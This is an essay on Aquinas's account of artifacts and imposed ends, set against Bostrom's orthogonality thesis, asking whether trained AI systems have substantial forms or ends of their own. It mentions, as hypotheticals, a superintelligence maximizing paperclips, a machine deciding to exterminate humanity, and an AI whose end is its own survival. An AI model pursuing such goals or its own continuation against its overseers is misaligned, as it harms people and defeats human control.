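# Thomist artifacts, imposed ends and the orthogonality thesis

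## What does Aquinas say about artifacts, and what does the orthogonality thesis claim?

Thomism is the school of philosophy and theology that follows Thomas Aquinas (ca. 1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar who taught in Paris and reworked Aristotle's philosophy within Christian thought. Thomists distinguish sharply between natural things, which have ends of their own, and artifacts, which people make. A bed is for sleeping on only because someone made it or uses it for that. The orthogonality thesis comes from the much more recent literature on the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its standard statement in 2012, which is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Together, the two doctrines raise the question of whether people can give a machine any end they choose, however capable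 it is, if it has only the ends they give it.

The argument from Aquinas's account of artifacts to the orthogonality thesis is a reconstruction. Aquinas wrote about artifacts such as beds and knives, Bostrom does not draw on Aquinas, and the Thomists who discuss computers each supply only some of the steps.

### Matter, form and a bronze statue

Aquinas held a version of hylomorphism, the view that material things consist of matter and form. In *On the Principles of Nature*, he explains it with a bronze statue. The bronze is the matter, which can become a statue but could also become something else. The shape a sculptor gives it is the form, which makes it actually a statue. Before the sculptor starts, the bronze lacks that shape. Aquinas calls this lack privation and counts it as a third thing required for anything to come into being.

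Aquinas distinguishes simply existing, as a man does, from being a certain way, as when a man is white. A substantial form gives a thing its existence, makes it the single thing it is and grounds its natural powers. An accidental form makes something that already exists be a certain way. The difference shows in what was there before the change. The statue's shape is an accidental form because the bronze was already bronze before the sculptor touched it, and its existence does not depend on the shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* gives the example of Socrates, who undergoes an accidental change when he falls into a vat of dye and turns blue. When he dies, a substance goes out of existence.

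Aquinas generalizes from the statue to the rule that "all artificial forms are accidental." His reason is that art works only on materials that nature has already supplied complete. Thomists dispute which man-made things the rule covers, but they agree that it covers statues, beds and knives.

Matter and form alone cannot account for the statue, because bronze does not shape itself. Something has to act on it, and Aquinas says that whatever acts does so for an end. The statue therefore has the four causes that Aquinas takes over from Aristotle. The bronze is its material cause, the shape is its formal cause, and the sculptor is its efficient cause. The final cause is the sculptor's purpose, such as honoring a dead general. Aquinas puts this end first and describes it as the cause of the other causes' causing, because the sculptor works, and the bronze receives its shape, only for the sake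 of the end.

Aquinas also calls the efficient and final causes "extrinsic," by which he means here only that the sculptor and the goal, unlike the bronze and the shape, are not part of the statue. The word does not imply in this passage that somebody imposed the goal from outside.

An agent can have an end without knowing it. An agent that could act in several ways has to recognize its end in order to settle on one of them, but a natural agent does not, because nature has already fixed its action. Aquinas borrows an example from the Persian philosopher Avicenna of a practiced guitar player, who does not deliberate over each string and would play badly if he did. If even a voluntary agent can act for an end without deliberating, a natural one certainly can, and for it to "intend" an end is just to have a natural inclination toward it. Aquinas therefore uses "inclination" for any tendency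 toward an end, with or without knowledge. So a Thomist cannot dismiss talk of a machine's ends merely because the machine is not conscious, and has to ask where those ends come from.

### The buried bed and the falling knife

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle distinguishes natural things from artificial ones by whether they have within them a principle of motion and rest, where "motion" includes growth and alteration as well as change of place. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) have such a principle. A bed or a coat, as a bed or a coat, has "no innate impulse to change," but it does have one insofar as it happens to consist of earth or stone.

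The most important phrase here is "so far as", which Aristotle explains with the example of a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only by coincidence. He treats himself because he knows medicine and recovers because he was sick, and most patients don't know medicine. Any source of change within an artifact is there by the same kind of coincidence.

Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker, imagined that a buried bed rotted and its wood sent up a shoot. The shoot would be wood, not a bed, so he concluded that the bed's real nature is the wood and its arrangement is incidental. He then suggested that wood might stand to earth as the bed stands to wood, in which case every form in the world is a passing condition of some basic stuff. Aristotle agrees about beds but uses the same test against this wider conclusion. A man, unlike a bed, comes from another of his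 kind, so by Antiphon's own standard the human form is a nature.

Aquinas's commentary on this book, in the part headed *The Principles of Natural Science*, adds the example that Thomists still use. A dropped knife falls because of something within it that belongs to it as iron, not as a knife. Aquinas held the medieval view that heavy bodies tend downward because of their own form, but the distinction doesn't depend on that view. For example, a knife rusts because it is iron, not because it is a knife.

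A thing can pass the test without starting its own motion. Aquinas raises the objection that when fire heats water, the cause of the change is outside the water, yet the heating is natural. He answers that the inner principle may be passive, since water has a natural potency for being heated. A thing is therefore an artifact because its matter has no natural potency for the form the craftsman gives it, not because it depends on an outside mover (or, by extension, on a power supply).

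According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* (2022), Aquinas's commentaries are largely paraphrase, and the passages most likely to give his own thought are those where he breaks off to explain something. By that standard, the knife example probably reflects his own view. Aristotle's chapter mentions beds, coats, houses and statues but no knife, and Aquinas returns to the knife in an aside on the early philosophers. He says there that the form of the knife comes to iron that already exists in act, and he thinks the early philosophers were wrong to believe about all forms what is true of artificial ones. He gives the same doctrine in *On the Principles of Nature*, which is not a line-by-line commentary.

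### Intrinsic and imposed ends

If an artifact has no inner principle of change as an artifact, its purpose must come from outside it. Edward Feser (2011), in the blog essay *Nature versus art*, illustrates this with a hammock that Tarzan ties together from living liana vines. The vines have a built-in tendency to do things like take in water and grow, but not to hold a sleeper. Tarzan has to keep pruning and retying them because their natural growth would otherwise spoil the hammock. Growth is an intrinsic end of the vines, one they tend toward because of what they are, while holding Tarzan up is an imposed end, which they have only because he directs them to it.

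A hammock made from living vines shows the contrast clearly because the vines tend to grow out of place. Feser then considers a hammock made from dead vines, which no longer do this. Their fibers still have no tendency toward being a hammock. They are durable, but durability would suit them to many other uses as well. The hammock's end is therefore still imposed rather than intrinsic, even though the vines don't visibly resist it.

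In a later essay, *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) distinguishes three ways of drawing the line between nature and art. The first, Aristotle's, is by the source of a thing's change and stability. The second is by form. A thing with a substantial form has properties and powers that do not reduce to those of its parts, while the hammock's powers do reduce to those of the vines, together with Tarzan's intention to use them in a certain way. The third is by whether a thing's end is intrinsic or imposed. Feser treats the three as closely related, and he explains an artifact's form by its end, and its power by its form. Tarzan wants something that will bear an adult's weight, so he ties the vines in a particular way, and the accidental form he gives them produces the power to do so.

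In the same essay, Tarzan forgets his hammock, the vines die, and the heap of fiber on the ground happens to block water running between the trees, as a dam would. But nobody made the heap or uses it as a dam, and the fibers have no tendency to dam anything, so on Feser's account damming water is not an end of the heap. Behavior that looks purposeful can therefore come from a thing's nature, from its maker, or from neither.

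Feser classifies computers as artifacts in both essays. In the earlier one he lists them with watches, cars and doorstops and gives no separate argument for them. In the later one he says that a computer has accidental form, reducible powers and teleology (directedness toward an end) that is derivative. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, treats advanced AI systems as complex artifacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. Tabaczek, of the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, also calls AI systems artifacts, and asks whether categories that philosophers developed for human dispositions should apply to an artifact's "virtues".

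### Intellect and will

Aquinas sorts inclinations by the knowledge that goes with them. In *The will of the angels*, a question of his *Summa theologiae* on New Advent, he says that plants and lifeless bodies tend toward their good without knowledge, while animals tend toward particular goods that they sense, such as something sweet. Beings with intellect know what goodness is, so they can tend toward good in general, and he calls this tendency will. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra gentiles*, has the same scheme. By intellect he means an immaterial power to grasp universal natures and truths, which takes more than skill at solving problems. In *The Objects of the Will*, he ties the will to the good with an argument that applies to every appetite. An appetite is an inclination, and nothing inclines except toward what resembles and suits it. Since whatever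 exists is good in some respect, every inclination is toward some good. The will differs from lower appetites in that it follows an understanding of its object as good. In *The Will*, Aquinas holds that the will clings to its final end, beatitude or complete happiness, as necessarily as the intellect clings to first principles, while choice concerns the means to that end.

### Bostrom's thesis

In the AI literature, "intelligence" usually has a much thinner sense. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines it as instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." It states the orthogonality thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom means that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal." In his deliberately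 silly examples, a superintelligence's only basic goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to compute digits of pi forever, or to maximize the number of paperclips.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions, which Bostrom regards as weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A system may not count as having a goal unless the goal is properly connected to how it makes decisions, which also takes processing power. A self-modifying mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote that is important for any comparison with Aquinas, Bostrom also limits the thesis to which combinations are logically possible. The thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

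The obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognize what is worth pursuing and pursue it. One reply draws on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, insight alone cannot give an agent a goal. Hume's view would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire.

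Bostrom handles rationality in the same way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and planning is all that "intelligence" means here. This definition protects the thesis against many objections, but it also makes the thesis a claim about something narrower than many people mean by intelligence.

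The thesis is still used and disputed. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes it as a statement of logical independence and uses it to contrast intelligence, which optimizes within a given goal, with wisdom, which governs the optimizing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may well be a good account of how intelligence arose in animals, but it is a weaker objection to Bostrom's own formulation, because he is asking which agents are possible and expects an artificial mind to lack the motives that evolution gave to living ones.

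### Where the two doctrines seem to meet

A Thomist who accepts Aquinas's account of the will has good reason to reject orthogonality for any being with an intellect. Gonçalo Costa, writing as The Respectable Thomist in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, rejects it without using the term. He argues against the film plot in which a machine becomes brilliant and decides to exterminate humanity. He traces the plot to voluntarism, by which he means the view that the will sets ends without guidance from the intellect, which only works out how to achieve them. Costa replies that true reason can recognize that exterminating humanity is evil, so a machine with a real intellect superior to ours would recognize this more clearly than we do and would never attempt it.

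Costa's conclusion is stronger than Aquinas's texts allow. In *The Objects of the Will* Aquinas says that a person can will something that isn't good, as long as they apprehend it as good. In *The Will* he adds that particular goods do not bind the will if they have no necessary connection to beatitude, and that even goods with that connection do not bind it until the connection is evident. The demons in his theology, who share the nature of the angels, are also a counterexample to the idea that great intellect guarantees good conduct.

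Aquinas does rule out a mind that understands goodness and yet has paperclips as its ultimate end without seeing anything good in them, which Bostrom's graph includes as a possibility. Aquinas holds that every will has the same final end, beatitude, and that whatever else it wants, it wants as good in some way. Beings with intellect can differ widely in their other goals, but not in their final end.

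The conflict seems to disappear when the subject is a machine. Costa thinks that inert matter cannot acquire an intellectual soul and that a large language model only processes data. Without an intellect, a machine has no will in Aquinas's sense, and so no necessary desire for beatitude. On Feser's account of artifacts, a computer, as a computer, has no intrinsic end either. Such a machine resembles the arrow in *The will of the angels*, Aquinas's example of a thing that acts only because another directs it. The archer picks the target, and nothing in the arrow inclines it toward one target over another.

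Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that these facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack some faculty that full understanding requires. Thomists have long recognized a faculty of that sort, and they say that machines lack it. Costa scornfully describes the modern intellect as a calculating engine that finds efficient means to ends fixed elsewhere, which is very nearly how Bostrom defines intelligence. The two disagree about whether such an engine deserves to be called intelligent, but much less about whether it could serve a terrible end.

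So far, the agreement is only apparent. Having no end of its own does not obviously mean that a thing could have any end, and Bostrom writes about agents that pursue final goals, which a hammock does not do. But before either difficulty matters, the Thomist has to show that a trained AI system belongs in the same category as a hammock or a knife. That argument starts with Aquinas's reason for denying that artifacts have substantial forms.

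## Why does Aquinas deny that artifacts have substantial forms, and does this cover AI systems?

Aquinas denies that artifacts have substantial forms because artisans work on materials that are already complete. Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, build on a passage that gives the underlying general principle that whatever comes to a thing after its complete being comes to it accidentally. A substantial form completes a thing, so every later form is accidental, whether it is a suntan or the shape of a table.

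### The axe and the starfish

Eleonore Stump, in *Aquinas* (2003), explains the argument using prime matter, which is matter considered apart from any form. Prime matter cannot exist on its own, and it is all that carries over when one substance turns into another. A substantial form organizes prime matter, while an accidental form organizes a thing that already exists. A statue can lose its shape and leave bronze behind, but if the bronze lost its substantial form and no other took its place, nothing would remain. A material thing can therefore have only one substantial form, since there would be no unformed matter left for a second one to organize. Rooney (2023), in *The Problem of Thomistic Parts*, adds that a thing with two substantial forms would exist twice over, which he thinks makes no sense.

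Stump gives the example of a barnacle that fastens itself to the back of a starfish. Each animal already has a substantial form and stays the kind of animal it was, so no new animal comes into existence, however firmly they stick together. Similarly, when someone makes an axe by joining a metal blade to a wooden handle, both materials stay what they were. The form of the axe is accidental because it organizes two complete things, and Stump concludes that "no artifact is a substance."

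The argument depends on the metal and the wood surviving the smith's work. If the work destroyed them and left something of a new kind, its form would organize prime matter, and the new thing would be a substance even though a smith made it. Whether a computer is a substance therefore depends on what happens to its materials, which people can investigate. Rooney counts this in favor of the Thomist view, because it lets empirical facts settle when several things compose one larger thing.

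Marmodoro and Page report that scholars of Aquinas generally accept Stump's conclusion, and they quote Jeffrey Brower, who in 2014 described it as apparently the majority opinion. Robert Pasnau says more carefully that artifacts are nonsubstances "with respect to their form." This matches Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, where he classes artificial bodies as substances only through their matter, so that a table is a substance only insofar as it is wood.

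Skrzypek's *Thomas Aquinas on Concrete Particulars* sets out Brower's reading, on which the table, as a table, is an accidental unity, a compound of a substance and an accidental form. Such compounds are very common. When Socrates sits down, there is a seated-Socrates, which lasts until he stands up. A bronze statue is the same type of compound. Skrzypek prefers a model, also held by Stump, on which a substance's accidents are among its own constituents. The statue is then the bronze together with one of its accidents, and it is part of the full reality of the bronze rather than a larger whole that contains the bronze. On both models, the sculptor makes a statue without adding a substance to the world.

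Artifacts with several parts raise a further problem. In *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysical Structure of Artifacts*, Skrzypek (2023) points to passages where Aquinas says that two substances cannot share an accidental form. But the form of an axe should belong to the blade and the handle together. If those passages hold without exception, the axe has no single form, only a shape in the blade, a shape in the handle and a relation between them. The problem is much worse for a computer, which has billions of parts. This is a difficulty for the standard account of artifacts, but it gives no reason to think they have substantial forms and, if anything, implies that a computer has less unity than a statue.

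The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham accepted something close to that result for all artifacts. According to Zupko's *Nothing in Nature Is Naturally a Statue* (2018), Ockham held that the parts of a house or bed have only spatial unity, and that the builder adds no artificial form to them, not even the accidental form that Aquinas allows.

### Frogs, snakes and bread

Aquinas himself allows exceptions to the rule. In the *Summa theologiae* he asks whether the substantial form of bread remains after a priest consecrates it. An objector argues that bread is artificial, so its form is an accident and must remain along with the bread's other accidents. In the translation on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Aquinas answers that nothing prevents art from making a thing with a substantial form, "as frogs and serpents can be produced by art." He adds that art does this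 through natural powers, not its own.

The frog example relies on a medieval belief that some animals arise from rotting matter without parents. On this view, someone who prepared the right matter could produce a frog much as a person lights a fire. In discussing which water is fit for baptism, Aquinas says that whatever form art gives is accidental, "except perchance when art applies a proper agent to its proper matter" (Aquinas.cc). Bread is a better example for a modern reader. In an early work that Marmodoro and Page quote, Aquinas says that mixing flour with water and baking it can produce a substantial form, by which bread is bread.

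Michael Rota, in a 2004 article that Marmodoro and Page discuss, concludes from such texts that "some artifacts are substances in virtue of their form." Brower thinks Rota reads Aquinas correctly, and suggests that Aquinas was contrasting two ways of producing things, by art and by nature, rather than two categories of thing. The question is still open. Thomas Davenport, a Dominican who teaches physics at Providence College, refers to "points of confusion and disagreement in recent scholarship" in a lecture abstract that appeared in *Aquinas on Artifacts and Artificial Forms* (Musings of Old Curmudgeon, 2025).

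The texts Rota cites conflict with Stump's conclusion but not with her argument. Stump first says that any "ordinary" artifact has only an accidental form, then drops the qualification a few lines later. Her argument applies to artifacts whose materials survive, as they do in an axe. It does not cover bread, because flour and water do not survive in the same way in a loaf.

Some things that nobody made also lack a substantial form of their own. Feser (2011) imagines vines that have grown by chance into the shape of a hammock, and compares them to a heap of stones that has collected at the bottom of a hill. Each is only an accidental arrangement of parts. A machine that came about by accident therefore wouldn't have a substantial form just because nobody built it, and the fact that people built a machine doesn't show that it lacks one.

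### The layers of an AI system

Several things in an AI system could be what has the form. Fourie describes such systems as layered, with hardware serving as matter for computing infrastructure, the infrastructure for a trained model, and the model for a deployed service, which operates within institutions. What counts as form at one level counts as matter at the next. People may impose different ends at different levels, and these ends can conflict. The silicon keeps its own nature throughout and conducts electricity in the same way whatever the service is for.

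Fourie takes this scheme from Aristotle and uses it to explain how artifacts can have complex organization. In Aquinas's terms, however, the scheme counts against the unity of the whole. If each layer is already a complete thing when the next one uses it, every new layer adds an accidental form, as when an axe-maker fits a finished blade to a finished handle.

The most plausible candidate is a trained neural network running on a chip. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs score better on some measure. As mere numbers, the weights do nothing. Aquinas makes a similar point about magicians' figures in *Summa Contra Gentiles*, where he says that shape is not a principle of action, since otherwise mathematical bodies would act.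 The chip does the acting, with electrical states in its memory cells representing the weights and its transistors doing the arithmetic. So the question is whether the chip acquires a substantial form once it holds a trained network.

### New powers in the whole

Marmodoro and Page distinguish three criteria that modern scholars have used to separate substances from artifacts on Aquinas's behalf. Stump's criterion is emergence, which a whole has if its properties and causal powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually, outside the whole. By this standard water is a substance, but an axe is not, because its properties and powers are just the sum of those of its blade and handle.

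Marmodoro and Page object that the criterion is too broad. A compass, an astrolabe and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device for astronomical calculation, can each do things that none of their parts can do. So can a computer, which they think Aquinas would plainly regard as an artifact. Stump herself recognized part of the problem, since she finds styrofoam closer to water than to an axe in terms of emergence, even though humans designed it. Rota's exception covers styrofoam but does not obviously cover the computer. Styrofoam qualifies because chemists make it by using natural powers, and Aquinas allows that art can produce substances in this way.

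A trained network is a harder case than an ordinary computer. Neither a single transistor nor a heap of them can translate a sentence. A chip with random weights in its memory cannot either, but the same chip can after training. On a literal reading of Stump's criterion, the chip with its network is therefore a substance.

A Thomist could reply that the network's ability is only the ordinary powers of transistors in a particular arrangement, which is how Feser treats the strength of Tarzan's hammock. Anyone with the weights and enough time could work out every output by arithmetic. But Stump compares the whole with its parts outside their arrangement, so this reply changes her criterion by including the arrangement. The new criterion may also exclude too much, because a critic could then ask why water's powers do not reduce to those of hydrogen and oxygen in a particular arrangement.

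Rooney defends Stump in another way. He thinks she never meant emergence as a sufficient test in the sense that Marmodoro and Page attack. She compares a substance with the things that could come to compose it, and on Aquinas's view those things change in kind when they do. Aquinas applies this strictly even to death, after which Socrates' body has an eye only in name. A memory chip doesn't change in this way. A technician can move it from one machine to another, and on the bench in between it is the same chip with the same powers. With Rooney's clarification, then, a trained network is not a substance. But the criterion now depends mostly on the change in the parts and much less on the new powers of the whole, so emergence is only weak evidence for or against something's being a substance.

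Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, accepts that AI systems might have emergent abilities but denies that they are substances. He imagines a program that corrects text with a general dictionary and then begins to handle words that the dictionary lacks, or to recognize patterns in irregular verbs. He says such an ability might be emergent and irreducible even if the designer planned for it. He classes AI systems as "sophisticated aggregates of parts" with various levels of accidental unity.

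Tabaczek considers the suggestion that a system's new dispositions might amount to a rudimentary intrinsic end. He answers that they depend on ends that engineers introduced, and that AI systems are in any case aggregates and artifacts. Dependence on engineers is not enough to rule out a substantial form, since bread depends on a baker and Aquinas still gives it one. His argument therefore depends on the claim that an AI system is an aggregate, which he asserts more than he defends. At least he does not base it on what machines currently cannot do. He quotes a 2022 judgment that the most articulate computers cannot meaningfully debate a sharp toddler, which AI progress has since overtaken, but he already considered such arguments less convincing than arguments about what AI systems are.

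### Natural powers and imposed ends

On Rota's account, art produces a substance only when natural powers bring about the new form. Some steps in chip-making seem to meet this condition. Manufacturers extract silicon from quartz and heat silicon in oxygen to form a layer of glass on it. In each case one substance appears to change into another, as when flour and water are baked into bread. This may show that people can manufacture silicon and glass as substances, but it doesn't show that the neural network, which comes later, is a substance.

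Training can look like baking, where the baker sets up the right conditions and lets the fire turn the dough into bread. Engineers choose the data, the measure of success and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the weights, and they often cannot explain why a particular weight has its value.

Training a network differs from baking bread in what the process does to its material. Fire has its own power to transform dough, whereas the training procedure is another program running on chips, and it changes only the pattern of electrical states in memory cells. Natural powers are at work in this, but they are at work in every artifact, as the hardness of iron is in a saw. They would have to produce a new kind of thing to count as an exception to Aquinas's rule. So Rota's criterion excludes a trained network fairly firmly. Some doubt remains because he explains how art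 can produce a substantial form but gives no independent way to recognize one. Marmodoro and Page read him as sharing Stump's view that emergence is characteristic of such forms, and to the extent that he does, he shares her difficulty with computers.

Feser's criterion is whether a thing's ends are intrinsic or imposed. Marmodoro and Page object that this does not explain the case of frogs made by a magician. If a magician produces a frog for some purpose, they ask whether its froglike tendencies are its own or are imposed by the magician's use. Feser can fairly easily reply that the frog would still catch flies and look for water, whatever the magician wanted it for. Those tendencies belong to the frog, and the magician's purpose is an additional end, like a rider's purpose for a horse.

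A more serious problem is that using Feser's criterion on AI can make the reconstructed argument circular. The argument tries to show that an AI system has only imposed ends because it is an artifact with no substantial form. This is circular if the evidence that it has no substantial form is that it has only imposed ends. Feser classifies computers as artifacts, and Fourie says that goals such as maximizing a reward function or serving users don't come from the nature of silicon or algorithms, just as being a sleeping surface doesn't come from the nature of wood. They may both be right, but anyone who doubts that a trained system's goals are all imposed will doubt the classification just as much. Feser's criterion should therefore persuade people that AI systems lack substantial forms only if they already accept that the systems' goals are all imposed.

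### Forms that reach every part

On Marmodoro and Page's own account, a substantial form "descends" into a substance, meaning that it explains why each part, as well as the whole, exists and is the kind of thing it is. A cat, for example, is more than matter arranged like a cat. As a cat develops, the embryo's original matter turns into flesh in accordance with the form of a cat, and for the rest of the cat's life its food turns into flesh, blood and bone in the same way. Some qualities of the earlier materials may survive in a moderated form, as lukewarm water keeps something of the hot and cold water mixed to make it, but no part of the cat simply remains what it was before.

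In a text that Marmodoro and Page quote, Aquinas says that the form of a house does not give the parts their being and species, and that the house is therefore one only by aggregation. Similarly, a smith chooses iron for a saw because iron is hard, and the form of the saw does not make it hard. Marmodoro and Page can also explain why emergence is a poor guide to whether a thing has a substantial form. A sundial tells the time, which its parts cannot do separately, but its form does not make the stone be stone.

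Bread is an intermediate case between a cat and a table. Every part of a loaf is bread, so the form of bread pervades the whole. But a loaf doesn't develop naturally, and a baker has to make it. Marmodoro and Page therefore call bread a "deficient" substance, and they note that frogs produced by art also have forms that pervade them without being the source of their generation. They appeal to Aquinas's commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where genuine substances are natural both in what they are and in how they come to be. Taken strictly, the second condition would keep any product of human art from being a genuine substance, however thoroughly the process transformed its materials.

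A trained network fails even the weaker condition that bread meets, because the chip's silicon is still silicon after training. An engineer can erase the weights and fill the same memory with photographs without any part of the chip changing its kind. She can also copy the weights to a second chip, which then does what the first one did, without changing what either chip is made of. This criterion gives a firmer result than the others because it depends on familiar facts about the hardware, not on a disputed judgment about which powers are new.

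Someone who thinks the network has a substantial form might answer that its real parts are units and connections, not pieces of silicon. What a unit does, such as respond to a certain word, depends on its place in the whole network, so in that sense the whole does make the parts what they are. But a keystone also depends on the arch around it to be a keystone, and it is a block of limestone with or without the arch. Aquinas's claim about the cat concerns what its flesh is, not just what the flesh does.

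This reply works better for Aquinas than for Aristotle. On Marmodoro and Page's reading, Aristotle counts artifacts as substances because an artifact's function unifies it, although less well than a form unifies an animal. A philosopher who followed Aristotle on this reading could admit an AI system as an inferior kind of substance. Aquinas, by contrast, holds that an artifact's form is added to materials that are already complete.

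### Statues that speak

Aquinas also considered statues that seemed to move and talk. He knew from Augustine that Hermes, the legendary Egyptian sage, had claimed people could make statues that had sense and spirit, foretold the future, and caused or cured illnesses. Some people explained such marvels by the power of the stars. Aquinas argues in the third book of the *Summa contra gentiles* that the stars could not give a statue life. The principle of life in a living thing is its substantial form, and nothing can receive a new substantial form without losing the one it had. A sculptor changes the shape of the copper, but the copper keeps its substantial form, so the statue cannot have received a principle of life.

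Aquinas applies the same argument he made about the axe to an object that appears to answer questions. The argument also applies to a trained chip with little alteration, because training changes the chip's electrical states as sculpting changes a material's shape.

His supporting arguments apply less well to AI systems. He says that anything with a principle of life needs the sense of touch, and that touch needs an organ with a balance of qualities that stone, wax and metal lack. This assumes a medieval theory of the senses. He also says that if the stars could produce living statues, such statues should sometimes appear without any art, as he believed frogs do, and they never have. Trained networks do not appear in nature either, but neither does styrofoam, which may well be a substance, so the absence of natural examples is weak evidence that something is not a substance. Finally, he argues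 that the stars alone can generate only the lowest animals, while a statue that revealed hidden things would be performing noble operations. He therefore takes an impressive performance as a reason to look for its source outside the statue.

Aquinas treats the talking as real. He says that speech and step-by-step reasoning belong to a rational nature, and that a statue's answers about stolen goods, for instance, could come only from understanding. He concludes that another intellect must supply this understanding, since neither the copper nor the stars can, and he goes on to argue that magicians deal with demons.

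A modern Thomist who accepts this has to account for language models, which also reason in words. They could say that the understanding belongs to other people, most obviously those who wrote the training text. Or they could say that fluent reasoning is not a reliable sign of understanding, in which case Aquinas's argument for an intellect behind the statue loses a premise. Costa, who says that a language model only processes data, could take either view. Someone who thinks the machine itself understands would have to explain, on Aquinas's principles, where the required form came from, given that training left the silicon as it was.

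### Does autonomy change the classification?

Braden Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, argues that the growing autonomy of AI may justify reinterpreting the line between artifacts and natural substances. He starts from Aristotle's inner principle of motion. A wind-up toy lacks one, since it has a source of motion only because somebody put it there. Cooper thinks recent AI agents are different because they perform tasks with very little human input, and he adds that some robots can now reproduce. He proposes a spectrum along which AI systems may move in either direction as they develop. He does not call them natural substances, since they do not come to be by nature.

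Cooper considers what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the finality argument, which holds that an AI would never change the final goal its creator gave it because it would have no basis for doing so. Its self-direction would then always serve somebody else's task. Cooper finds the objection inconclusive, because AI autonomy will keep improving and AI agents can already act independently in ways that other artifacts cannot.

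Cooper is right about the trend, but autonomy is the wrong measure. In Aquinas's example, water does not heat itself, yet its heating is natural. A wind-up toy with a spring that lasted a year would need less attention than an ordinary one, but it would still be a wind-up toy. Cooper would have to show that an agent's activity belongs to it because of what it is, and its lack of supervision does not show this.

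Aquinas allows for degrees of a sort, saying that natural bodies are substances "more" than artificial ones. On Marmodoro and Page's account, bread lies between the best and worst cases. These degrees depend on how thoroughly a form determines its material, not on how much a thing can do unaided, so a loaf of bread ranks above a robot that can run a warehouse.

Cooper's example of robots that reproduce, xenobots built by researchers from frog cells, could matter to a Thomist for a different reason. Their material is already alive, and the builders use its natural powers, so xenobots have more in common with the frogs in the *Summa theologiae* than with a chip. If the cells only stick together, a xenobot is like the barnacle on the starfish. If they come to live as a single organism, on Rota's account people have made something with a substantial form. But that result would depend on the powers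 of living cells, and a network on a silicon chip gets no closer to it by needing less supervision.

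## How does an artifact get its end, and can that end become its own?

On the Thomist account, a trained network with only an accidental form has to get its end from somebody. It hardly matters who gives a bed its end, because the carpenter and the sleeper want the same thing from it. The source can matter a great deal for an AI system, because one company may design the chip, another may train the model, and a bank may use the model to judge people, and each may want something different from it.

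### Makers and users

In *Design and Teleology*, Koons gives the example of a dishwasher, which has the end of washing dishes because its designer and users intend it to. He calls such imposed ends external teleology, and a thing's intrinsic ends immanent teleology. He does not say whose intention counts if the designer and user disagree, as when someone uses a dishwasher to poach a salmon.

Aquinas does rank them. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, he says that the navigator directs the shipbuilder, because the navigator knows what a ship has to do at sea, and the shipbuilder directs the carpenter who cuts the wood. The navigator judges what shape the rudder should be, and the shipbuilder judges what wood to make it from. Aquinas concludes that an artifact's matter is for the sake of its form, and its form for the sake of its use. He adds that "we are in a sense the end of all artificial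 things," since the end of a house can mean either the dwelling or the person who lives there.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) has an example that fits this ranking fairly well. A neural network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550 based on her financial records and social media history, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. In Aquinas's terms, the bank is the navigator, and the programmers who trained the network are the shipbuilders. Lucie types in her details, but she is not the user in the relevant sense, because she has no say in what a good score should reflect and the system does not exist for her benefit.

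The ranking works less well for a general-purpose language model. Aquinas gives the navigator authority because of what the navigator knows about ships, but most chatbot users know little about how a chatbot should be built. The companies that train such models also decide much of what other people may use them for, like a shipbuilder who decides where his ships may sail. A Thomist would probably have to say that such a model has several imposed ends, some of which conflict. Fourie's layered account already allows this.

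Cappelen and Dever ask about an AI's end because they want to explain what makes a state inside SmartCredit a judgment that Lucie is a high risk. They think part of the explanation may be what the state is for. The end could derive from the designers' intentions, be whatever promotes the system's own survival or a machine's equivalent of survival, or belong to the people and the AI together as a single system. They do not argue for any of these, but they suggest asking which would give the people who interpret the system the most knowledge.

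A Thomist would not decide the matter that way, because a vine tends to grow whether or not anyone learns something by saying so. The appeal to designers' intentions is close to Koons's view of the dishwasher. The idea of a joint end resembles what Aquinas says about tools in *On the Power of God*, where an axe contributes to the craftsman's work through the craftsman's power, not its own. The axe and the craftsman then share one end, which is the craftsman's. Only the appeal to survival would give the AI an end of its own, but that appeal works only if the AI has a good of its own to preserve, which the Thomist denies.

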